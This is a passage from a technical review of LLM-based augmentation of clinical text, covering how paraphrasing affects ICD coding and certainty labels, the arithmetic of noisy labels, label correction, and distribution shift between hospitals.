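Paraphrasing reduced performance most on ICD coding. Paraphrasing whole notes lowered micro F1 by 4 to 11 percentage points, and chunking reduced the loss to between 1.5 and 4.5 points. Signs that a patient is close to death usually appear throughout the record, but the evidence for a diagnosis code may be one short phrase in a list of past conditions. The classifier had to choose from 7,942 codes, many of them for minor or long-standing problems that a summary would leave out. Among the main categories of concept, Llama omitted medical devices most often, and some devices, such as pacemakers, have their own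 codes.

The researchers tried prompts that asked for anything from minimal changes to substantial revision and simpler English. These altered the wording a great deal but barely affected the downstream scores. Mixtral, which is considerably larger than Mistral, scored 0.548 on ICD coding when it rephrased by chunk, almost the same as Mistral.

### Adding rephrased notes to real ones

In the test closest to ordinary augmentation, the researchers added Mistral's chunked paraphrases to the real training notes and scored the classifier on real notes only. They reported results for all codes and for the 391 rarest, each of which appeared ten times in the whole dataset.

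| Training notes | Micro F1, all codes | Macro F1, all codes | Micro F1, rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.564 | 0.174 | 0.036 |
| Real plus rephrased | 0.570 | 0.214 | 0.104 |

Paraphrases with missing details can still help the classifier learn rare codes that depend on details, partly because the real notes stay in the training set and partly because there are so few of them for each code. About 73% of the data was for training, which gives a rare code around seven real examples. If a paraphrase has an 80% chance of keeping the phrase that justifies the code, seven paraphrases add five or six sound examples and one or two mislabelled ones. Adding them is worthwhile when the classifier would otherwise almost never get the code right, but not when a common code already has thousands of sound examples.

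The mislabelled copies also do limited harm because the details lost vary from note to note, which leaves the classifier no consistent wrong pattern to learn. The rewording changes incidental phrases that the classifier might otherwise memorise as signs of a rare code.

The 95% confidence intervals for rare codes are wide, at 0.017 to 0.060 without the paraphrases and 0.060 to 0.149 with them. The test set held only about one positive case per rare code, roughly 430 in all. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and "nearly tripled" is only the best single estimate. The researchers also report *p* < 0.01 from a t-test. If they treated their 1,000 bootstrap samples as independent observations, the *p*-value is not very informative, and the intervals are more reliable. Even the higher score is far too low for practical use, because an F1 of 0.10 with equal precision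 and recall means missing nine cases in ten.

The gain for all codes is more precise but tiny. Its intervals, 0.562 to 0.567 and 0.567 to 0.574, barely separate.

The rise in macro F1 from 0.174 to 0.214 may be the most encouraging result. The 391 rarest codes make up about 5% of all codes, so their improvement accounts for less than a twentieth of that rise. Very common codes cannot account for the rest, since micro F1 hardly changed, so most of the benefit must have gone to codes that are uncommon but not among the rarest.

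Like several of the word-replacement experiments, the comparison had no arm that repeated the real notes, so some of the gain may come from extra training on rare codes. *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025) reports little improvement in accuracy from generating new notes for such codes instead of paraphrasing real ones.

### How much of a generated corpus is new

MIMIC-Ext-SynNotes contains about 9 billion words, but these are six versions of the same 4.6 million notes, so it adds less new clinical information than a reader might expect from its size.

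Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, measured the gap between size and content in a different kind of corpus. Their pipeline used a 70-billion-parameter model to extract entities, relations, question-and-answer pairs and other items from 167,034 patient narratives. It produced 2.51 billion tokens, and they traced where each one came from:

| Origin | Share of tokens |
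|---|---|
| Source narratives copied alongside extracted items | 67.5% |
| Generated text that repeats other generated text | 11.9% |
| Identifiers and other fixed fields | 9.7% |
| Unique text | 10.9% |

Even the unique text includes one copy of each source narrative. Model-written text that appeared only once came to 168.5 million tokens, or 6.7% of the total.

Repeated text also made training less effective. Lazem and Teahan continued pretraining a clinical model on either the raw corpus or a de-duplicated one, using the same number of words for each. They then tested how well each version recognised disease names in two outside collections. De-duplication raised F1 from 0.672 to 0.701 on one and from 0.603 to 0.617 on the other. They expected rare diseases to benefit most but found no reliable gain for them.

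These percentages do not apply to rephrased notes, since most of the repetition came from attaching the source text to every extracted item. The closest equivalent is the part of the pipeline that wrote one summary per patient, where only 0.0005% of tokens were duplicates. A corpus of rephrased notes would probably have a similarly low rate of duplication.

That good score would be misleading because the method counts a passage as unique if its wording differs from every other passage. It would count both "three days of shortness of breath" and "dyspnea for three days" as new. Paraphrasing gives a model more ways to describe the same patients, which is useful, but it cannot add a presentation that none of those patients had. Paraphrased notes also lack much of the privacy protection that people expect from synthetic notes.

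### Which labels survive a paraphrase

Augmentation by paraphrase depends on copying each note's label to the new version. Whether that is safe depends on what the label describes.

Outcome labels are the safest, because rewording a note cannot change whether the patient died. The only risk is that the paraphrase loses too much of the evidence a model needs to learn the label, and for mortality enough remained. DRGs appear similar, although low accuracy on the real notes makes small losses hard to detect.

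ICD codes also describe the patient, but they depend on particular statements in the note. If a paraphrase drops the only mention of osteoporosis, the code is still true of the patient but no longer matches the text. A classifier trained on that copy has to connect osteoporosis to something else in the note. The mismatch is label noise, even if every sentence in the paraphrase is correct. Codes for the main reason for admission are presumably safer than codes for background conditions, because a paraphrase is unlikely to omit the central problem.

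Paraphrasing more easily invalidates labels for whether a finding is present, absent or possible. The invented paraphrase above omits pneumonia, so the text no longer supports a "pneumonia absent" label. A model can also keep a finding but change how certain it sounds. One chest X-ray report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase by the model Qwen3 8B attributed the space to the disease.

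*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models paraphrased 800 sentences from MIMIC chest X-ray reports. Depending on the model, between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Across all the rewriting tasks in the study, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

The researchers chose half of the sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", so the rate for an ordinary report may be lower. The judge, another language model called GPT-5.4 mini, also counted slight differences, so not every shift would change a label. It agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did, but the raters often disagreed with each other about which sentence sounded more certain.

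Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found more severe changes when models did more than paraphrase. They marked 9,184 diagnostic statements in 1,200 clinical documents and had three models write either a handover summary for clinicians or a plain-language version for patients. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve hedges did not fully solve the problem. These figures should not be taken as estimates for paraphrasing, because both tasks encourage a model to shorten or simplify, although paraphrases of whole notes also condense the text.

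These errors are worse than the scattered omissions in ICD codes because they consistently skew in one direction. If paraphrases regularly turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" while keeping the label "uncertain", a downstream model learns to label firm statements as uncertain, and more paraphrases would reinforce the mistake.

Entity labels do not carry over even to a perfect paraphrase, so someone or some program has to mark the entities again.

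### Restricting what the model may change

One remedy is to tell the model exactly which terms to keep. A general instruction not to change any medical information worked poorly in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, where a small Llama model rephrased 300 notes. The model lost 49% of the medical keywords and added unsupported ones equal to 59% of the original number. Some of these changes were harmless, since replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea" counts as one loss and one addition. But after the researchers mapped synonyms to the same medical concept, the figures were still 44% lost and 29% added.

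Their own method first runs a small biomedical tagger over the note to find diseases, symptoms and other clinical terms. The prompt then lists these terms and tells the larger model to preserve them. If the tagger finds a share *r* of the critical terms, the larger model alters a listed term with probability *ε*, and it alters an unlisted one with probability *p*, then the expected share of altered terms is at most:

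*rε* + (1 − *r*)*p*

For example, with *r* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the limit is 0.18 instead of 0.5. An imperfect tagger therefore helps as long as the model is less likely to alter a term when told to keep it.

In the experiments, the list of protected terms raised the share of concepts preserved from 56% to 73%. It reduced added concepts only from 29% to 26%, which makes sense because a list of terms to keep does not stop a model from adding others.

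Protected paraphrases gave the highest readmission accuracy with both downstream models. BERT scored 0.721 without augmentation, 0.736 with plain paraphrases and 0.757 with protected ones, while Qwen-3 scored 0.526, 0.520 and 0.599. These results do not show that plain paraphrasing is harmful, because Qwen-3's drop of 0.006 with plain paraphrases is well within the error of about 0.04.

*ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) restricted the rewrite much further by having a Llama model expand only the acronyms. This was a good target because, in a set of MIMIC notes, 22% of the passages that experts had marked as evidence for ICD codes contained an acronym or abbreviation. In one discharge summary, the only evidence for a urinary tract infection was "uti", and an earlier system had missed the code.

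They combined the expanded notes with consistency training, which penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for two versions of a note. The quantity it minimises is:

loss = ½(error on the original + error on the expanded note) + *α* × disagreement

The disagreement term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over both directions. Setting *α* = 0.05 worked best. Le and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 50 most common codes with Llama models of four sizes to test how much the quality of the rewrite mattered.

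| Model that expanded the acronyms | Acronyms expanded correctly | ICD micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (consistency training only) | – | 0.747 |
| 1 billion parameters | 18.8% | 0.739 |
| 3 billion | 31.0% | 0.747 |
| 8 billion | 46.3% | 0.748 |
| 70 billion | 60.8% | 0.750 |

The worst rewriter hurt performance more than the best one helped. Expansion without consistency training raised micro F1 very slightly, from 0.735 to 0.738. Extra training cannot explain this gain, because Le and colleagues halved the number of passes through the doubled dataset in that run.

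On 50 rare codes with only 249 training notes in total, the full method reached a micro F1 of 0.481, compared with 0.314 for an earlier system built on the same pretrained model. This improvement is much larger, but consistency training and added synonyms for the code names also contributed to it, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

The rewriter helps despite its 61% accuracy. The scoring is strict, so "deep vein thrombosis" counts as wrong where the reference has "deep venous thrombosis". Other errors are real, such as when the 70-billion-parameter model expanded "opa" (oropharyngeal airway) to "office of personnel administration". Le and colleagues suspect that such mistakes do little damage when the acronym is unrelated to any ICD code.

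## Generating labelled notes and correcting their labels

Unlike a paraphrase, a note generated from a label can describe a new patient. Apartsin and Aperstein count this among the main reasons to generate clinical text, because researchers can deliberately sample rare presentations and dangerous edge cases. But no clinician examined the invented patient, and there is no original note to check the generated one against, as there is with a paraphrase. Its label is therefore only as reliable as the model that wrote the note or the model that read it.

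### From label to text and from text to label

Li, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*, tried both directions on the task of finding sentences in health records that describe signs of Alzheimer's disease. They sorted the signs into nine categories, such as cognitive impairment and coping strategies. Two medical professionals provided the gold labels by marking 16,194 sentences in the notes of 76 US veterans with the disease.

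For the text-to-label direction, the researchers gave Llama 65B the annotation guidelines and random sentences from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The model picked out relevant sentences and assigned each a category. In a second pass, it had to give a reason for each label and confirm or reject it. The resulting dataset had 16,069 real sentences with machine-made labels.

For the label-to-text direction, GPT-4 received the guidelines but no patient text. It wrote passages that illustrated the categories and marked the relevant sentences, 16,047 in total.

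Li and colleagues then trained three BERT-type models on the extra sentences, trained them further on the gold-labelled ones, and combined their predictions by vote. The test sentences were real and had gold labels.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MIMIC sentences labelled by Llama, then gold | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sentences written by GPT-4, then gold | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
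| Both, then gold | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Invented sentences helped more than real ones, probably because their labels were more accurate. Llama labelled 5,718 real sentences from MIMIC as "physiological changes", four times as many as the gold set had, but they made no difference to the score for that category. The 1,769 sentences that GPT-4 invented raised it by 22%. MIMIC's patients were in intensive care, where physiological changes are usually unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, so many of Llama's labels were probably wrong.

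GPT-4 is a stronger model than Llama 65B, so the experiment doesn't show that label-to-text is the better direction in general.

### How a generated note gets the wrong label

Suppose the prompt asks for a patient with heart failure, and the generator writes this invented note:

> 66M, adm w/ SOB x2d, wheeze. Father had CHF. Echo normal. Nebs + pred for COPD, d/c home day 3.
>
> Label: heart failure present

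The note mentions heart failure only in the patient's father. The patient has a lung disease, and his normal heart scan contradicts the label. A text-to-label model can produce the same mismatch by assigning a heart failure label to a real note because it contains "CHF", without accounting for the two words before it.

Other notes have a correct label but make it unnaturally obvious:

> 79F with heart failure, admitted for worsening heart failure. Classic heart failure symptoms. Treated for heart failure.

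A real note about a patient with heart failure may never name the disease, and may list only swollen legs, two typical drugs and a scan showing a weak heart. A classifier trained on generated notes that name the disease learns to rely on the words "heart failure" and misses patients whose notes don't contain them.

GPT-4 did something similar in the sample that Li and colleagues published. The sentence it marked as "coping strategy" begins "He also suggested some coping strategies". In the same passage, an emergency department diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, which the researchers call unlikely. Textbook examples like these may explain why GPT-4's sentences raised precision and lowered recall.

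Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMCARE*, had the same problem when they simulated the speech of people with cognitive impairment. Prompts that listed the expected signs, such as repetition and filler words, produced repetitive and unnatural transcripts. The researchers used those cues only to fine-tune the generators, then produced the transcripts with neutral prompts.

In the text-to-label direction, the equivalent failure is a labeller that detects only explicit mentions. It marks subtle cases as negative, and the downstream model learns to miss them too.

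### The arithmetic of wrong labels

If a dataset combines 200 real notes with 2% wrong labels and 800 synthetic notes with 15% wrong labels, the real notes contribute 4 errors and the synthetic notes 120, so 12.4% of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The effect on the downstream model depends heavily on the direction of those errors, for example whether most are false positives or false negatives.

Let *η* be the true probability that a note with a given wording is positive. Suppose that a share *a* of true positives have a negative label and a share *b* of true negatives have a positive one. The probability that the note has a positive label is then:

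*η*′ = (1 − *a*)*η* + *b*(1 − *η*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*η*

A learner that fits the noisy labels well ends up estimating *η*′, and it calls a note positive when *η*′ is above 0.5. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, this is the same as requiring:

*η* > (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. A patient with a 60% chance of having the disease gets a score of 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the model classifies the case as negative. It misses real cases because some real cases were labelled negative in the training data.

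If the two error rates are equal and below 0.5, the threshold stays at exactly 0.5, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) proves. The same 12.4% of wrong labels can therefore do very different things. Suppose the 1,000 notes contain 500 true positives and 500 true negatives:

| Where the 124 errors fall | *a* | *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on true positives | 0.248 | 0 | 0.66 |
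| Evenly on both | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.50 |
| All on true negatives | 0 | 0.248 | 0.34 |

Label errors that are equally likely in both classes still pull every score towards 0.5, so a note with a true probability of 0.9 scores only 0.80. The learner also needs more examples to find the boundary.

The bottom row resembles the result of an autism study. Woolsey, Bisht and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Large Language Models to Generate Synthetic Data*, had two versions of ChatGPT write 4,200 examples of behaviours meant to match diagnostic criteria. A clinician checked 140 and found 83% correctly labelled. Adding the examples raised a BERT classifier's recall by 13% and lowered its precision by 16%. This pattern would result if a generator often wrote behaviour that did not meet the requested criterion, because unrelated text would be labelled positive and the classifier's threshold would fall.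 The study does not isolate the cause.

### Repairing the threshold

Because *η*′ rises whenever *η* does, this kind of noise doesn't change the ranking of notes. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, points out that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right decision threshold. AUC depends only on ranking, so a model can keep a good AUC while its F1 falls.

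The repair is simple if the error rates are known. In the example with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.375, so lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.375 restores the correct decisions. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) instead change the quantity that the learner minimises. Their methods still reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of labels corrupted.

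Adding more noisy data does not help if the error rates are unknown. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems the noisy labels alone do not determine the best decision rule. One exception is a two-class problem in which half the cases are truly positive. The correct cut-off is then the share of positive labels in the noisy data, which is again 0.375 in the example. Few clinical conditions affect half of all patients, so in practice an expert has to check some labels.

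### Why generator errors break the formula

The formula assumes that every note within a class is equally likely to have a wrong label, but generators and machine labellers tend to make the same mistake on the same phrasing.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 true negatives, and 50 of them mention heart failure only as a family history. A labeller marks 40 of those 50 as positive and gets everything else right. Overall, *b* is only 0.04, and the formula gives an almost unchanged threshold of 0.48. But 80% of the labels on those 50 notes are positive, so the learner classifies all such notes as positive. Adjusting the overall cut-off cannot fix this without making other decisions worse.

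If the same 40 errors fell at random across the 1,000 negatives, about two would land on family-history notes, and the 48 correctly labelled family-history notes would outweigh them. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, that the harm depends on where the wrong labels fall in the range of inputs.

The formula also relies on synthetic and real notes looking alike. If a classifier can tell them apart, it could learn a separate rule for each. The synthetic labels, whether right or wrong, would then have little effect on its decisions on real notes.

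### Training a model to correct the labels

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinical NLP Performance through Language Model-Generated Synthetic Clinical Data*, accepted that a generator would produce wrong labels and repaired them afterwards. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some real examples with gold labels.
2. Put these examples in prompts and have a generator write new examples with labels, as many as the original training set contains.
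3. Fine-tune a separate model, the label corrector, on the same real examples.
4. Use the corrector to improve the labels of the synthetic examples.
5. Train the downstream model on the corrected examples, either alone or together with the gold data.

They describe the correction as an active learning step. Active learning normally means asking a person to label selected examples, but here a model labels them.

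The first tests used three tasks from DR.BENCH, a diagnostic reasoning benchmark, with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as generators.

| Task | What the downstream model has to do | Real training examples | Share used for prompts and corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a clinical sentence | 11,232 | 20% |
| A/P Reasoning | Decide how an item in the treatment plan relates to the assessment | 4,633 | 100% |
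| ProbSumm | List the patient's problems | 600 | 50% |

Training on uncorrected synthetic data alone greatly reduced performance on all three tasks. After correction, synthetic data gave competitive results on every task, whether it replaced the gold data or supplemented it. On MedNLI and ProbSumm, corrected synthetic data alone performed almost as well as the gold data. On A/P Reasoning, gold plus synthetic data beat the best earlier result from gold data alone.

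Correction targets the labels rather than the writing, so the recovery suggests that label errors caused much of the original drop. The trends were similar for both generator sizes, so using the larger one did not avoid the problem. However, Llama 2 is an old model, and a current one would probably produce fewer notes that contradict the prompt.

The A/P Reasoning result doesn't show whether the method saves expert time, because Chen and colleagues used every gold label in the training set to build the prompts and the corrector. MedNLI and ProbSumm provide better evidence, but the corrector still needed about 2,250 gold examples for MedNLI and 300 for ProbSumm, and few hospitals have 2,250 for a new task.

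### Grading esophagitis with 200 labelled notes

A second experiment used real hospital notes about cancer patients to detect esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet that radiotherapy can cause, and to grade its severity. Chen and colleagues divided this into three classification tasks. With over 3,600 annotated real notes, macro F1 on the three was 0.92, 0.82 and 0.74.

The notes were too long to use directly, so GPT-3.5 summarised their information about the condition and then wrote new summaries in the same form. Llama 2 had failed to produce reliable summaries. For generation and correction, the researchers used 200 of the 1,243 gold notes in the training set.

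A model trained only on the corrected synthetic summaries outperformed one trained on the 200 gold notes and performed about as well as one trained on all 1,243. Combining gold and synthetic data worked best.

A downstream model can learn more from the corrector's labels than from the 200 notes used to train the corrector, because the corrector's scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples and the extra text exposes the model to more ways of describing the same condition. But if the 200 notes include only a handful of severe cases, the corrector may mislabel such cases in the same way each time. Those mistakes do not cancel out, and the downstream model will copy them.

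Chen and colleagues also report that gold plus synthetic data scored about the same as gold data plus real notes with machine-made labels. This weakens the case for synthetic notes inside a hospital, which usually has plenty of real notes and lacks only the labels. It could skip the generator and run the corrector on the real notes. Synthetic notes are more useful to a team that cannot use or share real ones, but Chen and colleagues could not release their synthetic data because the real notes behind it contained protected patient information.

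In *Facilitating Clinical Information Extraction with Synthetic Data and Ontology*, Hu, He, Chen and colleagues later had GPT-4o-mini check its own synthetic data over several rounds and linked the extracted terms to a standard medical vocabulary. Both steps made the data more useful for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four note collections. The best mix was one synthetic example per human-labelled example, compared with four to one in the arithmetic above.

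### Getting more varied notes

Correct labels are of limited use if the notes all resemble each other. In *Does Synthetic Data Generation of LLMs Help Clinical Text Mining?*, an early test of label-to-text generation for entity recognition, Tang, Han and colleagues (2023) generated 1 to 30 sentences per entity and found that the benefit levelled off as the number grew.

*Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) found that plain prompts produce text with few distinct medical terms, a uniform style and too little detail. Including real examples in the prompt did not solve this. The paper's method, ClinGen, adds a randomly chosen topic and writing style to each prompt. The topic, such as a disease, comes from a medical knowledge graph or from a list of 300 that ChatGPT supplied. The style may be that of medical literature or a dialogue between patient and doctor.

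ClinGen assumed five real examples per class. With these examples alone, PubMedBERT's average F1 on two text classification datasets was 18.6. It rose to 40.7 with word substitution, 47.2 with back-translation and 59.0 with plainly prompted synthetic text, compared with 77.0 for the full real training sets. Across 18 datasets, ClinGen improved performance by an average of 8.7% with the base version of PubMedBERT and 7.7% with the large one. It widened the range of topics in the synthetic text but did not check whether the text matched its label.

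Sampling facts outside the model can also correct a generator's biases. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The team, which works for NHS England, now draws allergies at random according to their national prevalence and adds them to the prompt. A classifier trained on the earlier notes would have had almost no examples of patients without the allergy.

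In *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead varied the real examples in the prompt. They grouped 5,000 chest X-ray reports into 50 clusters by similarity and took one report from each. They then had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write new reports, giving it five of the 50 as examples each time. The downstream model started with 50 real reports and had to recognise five conditions, such as pneumonia, in real reports that a clinician had labelled.

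| Added reports | Number needed for an AUC of 0.85 | AUC with 375 added | Synthetic reports a clinician recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 0.98 | – |
| Synthetic, from varied examples | 112 | 0.94 | 52% |
| Synthetic, from random examples | 177 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Synthetic, from no examples | 176 | 0.90 | 96% |

By this measure, a synthetic report based on varied examples was worth about 0.9 of a real one, while the other synthetic reports were worth just under 0.6. Some of this advantage may come from a better choice of real reports, because the runs with varied examples also started from the 50 varied real reports and the others started from 50 random ones.

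The clinician could barely tell reports based on random examples from real ones, yet these reports were no more useful for training than reports the clinician identified as synthetic 96% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that aim mainly to make notes look realistic. *Generation of Bilingual Synthetic Clinical Notes for Realistic Data Augmentation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-informed prompts and a feedback loop to reproduce the language and structure of real notes. Such features may well matter, but a note can be convincing without adding anything new to the training data.

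### Where added text helped

Three recent studies tested augmented models on real text, with quite different amounts of real training data.

| Study and task | Real training data | Measure | Without added text | With added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolnour and colleagues, cognitive impairment | 116 transcripts | F1 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Ashofteh Barabadi and colleagues, liver metastases | 674 reports | F1 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
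| Same study, adrenal metastases | 1,506 reports | F1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Same study, lung metastases | 5,265 reports | F1 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| Cox and colleagues, cleft lip repair | 3 or 4 positive notes | AUC | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| Same study, all positive notes | About 68 positive notes | AUC | 0.981 | 0.977 |

The gains are small and mostly appear where real data are scarce.

Zolnour and colleagues used transcripts of people describing a picture rather than clinical notes, but the labels came from full clinical assessments. They fine-tuned five generators on the training transcripts. On 50 validation participants, the classifier's F1 was 78.17 without generated text, 81.02 with text from MedAlpaca-7B, a medical model, and 77.21 with text from LLaMA-70B, which is ten times larger.

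This does not establish that small medical models make better generators. One participant is 2% of the validation group, so the whole range of scores amounts to about two people. The researchers also picked each generator's settings by validation F1, which inflates all the scores. To save memory, they compressed the large model's weights and fine-tuned fewer of its layers, which put it at a disadvantage. The result does show that word overlap with real transcripts is a poor predictor of F1, because LLaMA-70B had the highest overlap and the lowest F1.

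On 71 test participants, F1 peaked at 85.65 with twice as many MedAlpaca transcripts as real ones. It fell to 81.87 with three times as many and 80.45 with four times as many, both below the score without augmentation. With GPT-4's transcripts, F1 peaked when the synthetic set was the same size as the real one. The confidence intervals for the peak and the baseline overlap. AUC barely changed, from 89.48 to 89.56, so the added text seems mostly to have shifted scores relative to the cut-off rather than improved the ranking. A second group, with only mild impairment, showed the same rise and fall, from 68.05 without synthetic text to 72.82 with an equal amount and 70.43 with twice as much.

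Ashofteh Barabadi and colleagues took real radiology reports labelled by radiologists and had Llama 3 write ten paraphrases of each report's summary section. The paraphrases' labels therefore had a much firmer basis than those of an invented note. The seemingly large adrenal gain is uncertain because the baseline varied by 6.4 points between runs. With a different fine-tuning technique, the same paraphrases raised the adrenal score by only 0.2. The 2.3-point gain for lung metastases in the paper's abstract comes from an experiment that used a fifth of the lung reports and the best of several ways to choose which ones to paraphrase.

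Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, generated surgeons' notes on cleft lip and palate operations with GPT-4o. The classifier had to recognise which operation a note described, an easy label for a generator to get right because the whole note is about the operation. When the training data included all the real notes, adding synthetic ones left no room for improvement. With only 5% of the positive notes, adding synthetic ones raised AUC by 0.014 for cleft lip and cleft palate and by 0.004 for bone grafting, much less than the variation between splits of the data. GPT-4o also saw several real notes as examples, so the "3 or 4 notes" condition drew indirectly on real notes from outside its training set. The synthetic notes appear to have come from one pool used for all ten random splits, in which case some of the example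 notes may also have been in a test set.

With 10% of the positive notes, adding ten synthetic notes for each real one raised the AUC for cleft palate from 0.945 to 0.956 but lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%. Adding only positive examples makes the classifier more likely to label a note positive, even if every training label is correct. A team that adds synthetic notes should therefore use real notes to reset the classification cut-off.

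### What the remedies cost

Expert review is the most trustworthy remedy, but it gives up much of the saving. At two minutes per example, checking all 4,200 of Woolsey and colleagues' examples would take 140 hours. Checking a sample of 140 takes under five hours, but it only estimates the error rate and leaves wrong labels outside the sample in place. The estimate that 83% are correct has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Estimating *a* and *b* separately requires enough examples of each class.

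Reviewers can also notice faults that no label check would find. A senior surgeon on Cox and colleagues' team read 30 of the synthetic notes and judged them acceptable, but noticed that they copied the detailed style of the surgeon whose notes were in the prompt. The only notes Poulett and colleagues have released so far cover 70 invented patients and passed checks by a language model. They plan a separate set with clinician review.

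A cheaper method is to keep a note only if two models agree on its label. Suppose each model is wrong 15% of the time on a yes-or-no label. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of notes, and only 3% of the agreed labels are wrong. But language models often misread the same phrases. If the two models share two thirds of their errors, they agree on 90% of notes, and 11% of the agreed labels are wrong.

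A checker is least independent when it is the same model that generated the notes. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies, GPT-4o-mini labelled its own synthetic messages and recovered the intended severity almost perfectly, so filtering by its labels would have removed almost nothing. A label corrector trained on real notes is more independent, which may be why it helped Chen and colleagues so much.

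Confidence filtering keeps a synthetic note only if a model trained on real notes assigns the intended label with high probability. This removes many notes whose text contradicts the label. It also removes correctly labelled but unusual notes, which are often the reason for generating text, and keeps those that make the label obvious.

Ashofteh Barabadi and colleagues split their training reports into five parts, trained a model on four parts at a time, and paraphrased only the reports that it got wrong in the fifth. For liver metastases, this gave an F1 of 86.1, compared with 85.0 for paraphrasing everything, with far fewer paraphrases. For adrenal metastases, it gave a lower F1, at 72.8 compared with 74.5. The method is reasonable when radiologists have supplied the labels. It would be risky with machine-made labels, because many of the model's apparent errors would be reports with wrong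 labels, and paraphrasing those reports would multiply the label errors.

The last option is to keep every synthetic note but count it for less. If each has weight *w*, the effective share of wrong labels in the earlier example is:

(4 + 120*w*) / (200 + 800*w*)

A weight of 0.25 lowers the share from 12.4% to 8.5%, the same as adding only 200 synthetic notes, but the model still trains on the wording of all 800. A weight of 0.1 lowers it to 5.7%. Lowering the weight also reduces the influence of correct synthetic labels, and clustered errors still bias the model in one direction wherever no real note contradicts them.

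The order of training can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained on generated sentences first and gold ones last, so that the gold labels could correct what the model had learned. ClinGen trained on real examples first and synthetic ones last, which makes sense with five real examples per class but leaves no later training on real labels to correct errors learned from the synthetic ones.

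## Preparing models for other hospitals and noisy input

A classifier trained on one hospital's notes can do well there and fail at another hospital, even if every training label was correct. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. Hospitals have different patients and different people writing the notes.

### A doctor's style as a false clue

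Imagine a hospital where Dr Adams runs the heart clinic and Dr Brown works elsewhere. Each has written 200 notes.

| Author | Heart failure | No heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 180 | 20 |
| Dr Brown | 20 | 180 |

Dr Adams opens every note with a phrase like "This is a pleasant 72-year-old woman", and Dr Brown never uses the word "pleasant". A classifier that flags every note containing "pleasant" as heart failure is right on 360 of 400 notes (90%) without using any medical information. At a second hospital, where half the patients have heart failure whatever their doctor's writing style, the same classifier is right half the time.

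Headings and tables can mislead a model in the same way. Clinicians who treat a particular group of patients often use the same template, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes*.

Pooling notes from several hospitals does not always help. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combined social-history sections from the University of Washington and MIMIC. Drug abuse appeared in 1,040 of the 2,528 Washington notes (41.1%) but only 371 of the 1,877 MIMIC notes (19.8%), probably because of how the two sets were sampled. A classifier trained on the combined notes could therefore learn to predict drug abuse from wording that is merely typical of Washington notes.

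One study trained classifiers on notes from two sources, with the positive notes split unevenly between them, and then varied that split in the test notes. With simple word features, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Giving the classifier the source as a separate input during training, then averaging its predictions over both sources at test time, kept the score between 0.90 and 0.94. This method lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when even more of the positive test notes came from Washington, because the source was then a useful clue.

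Another remedy, reweighting, counts the unusual notes more heavily. Each note gets the weight:

*w* = P(label) × P(author) / P(label and author)

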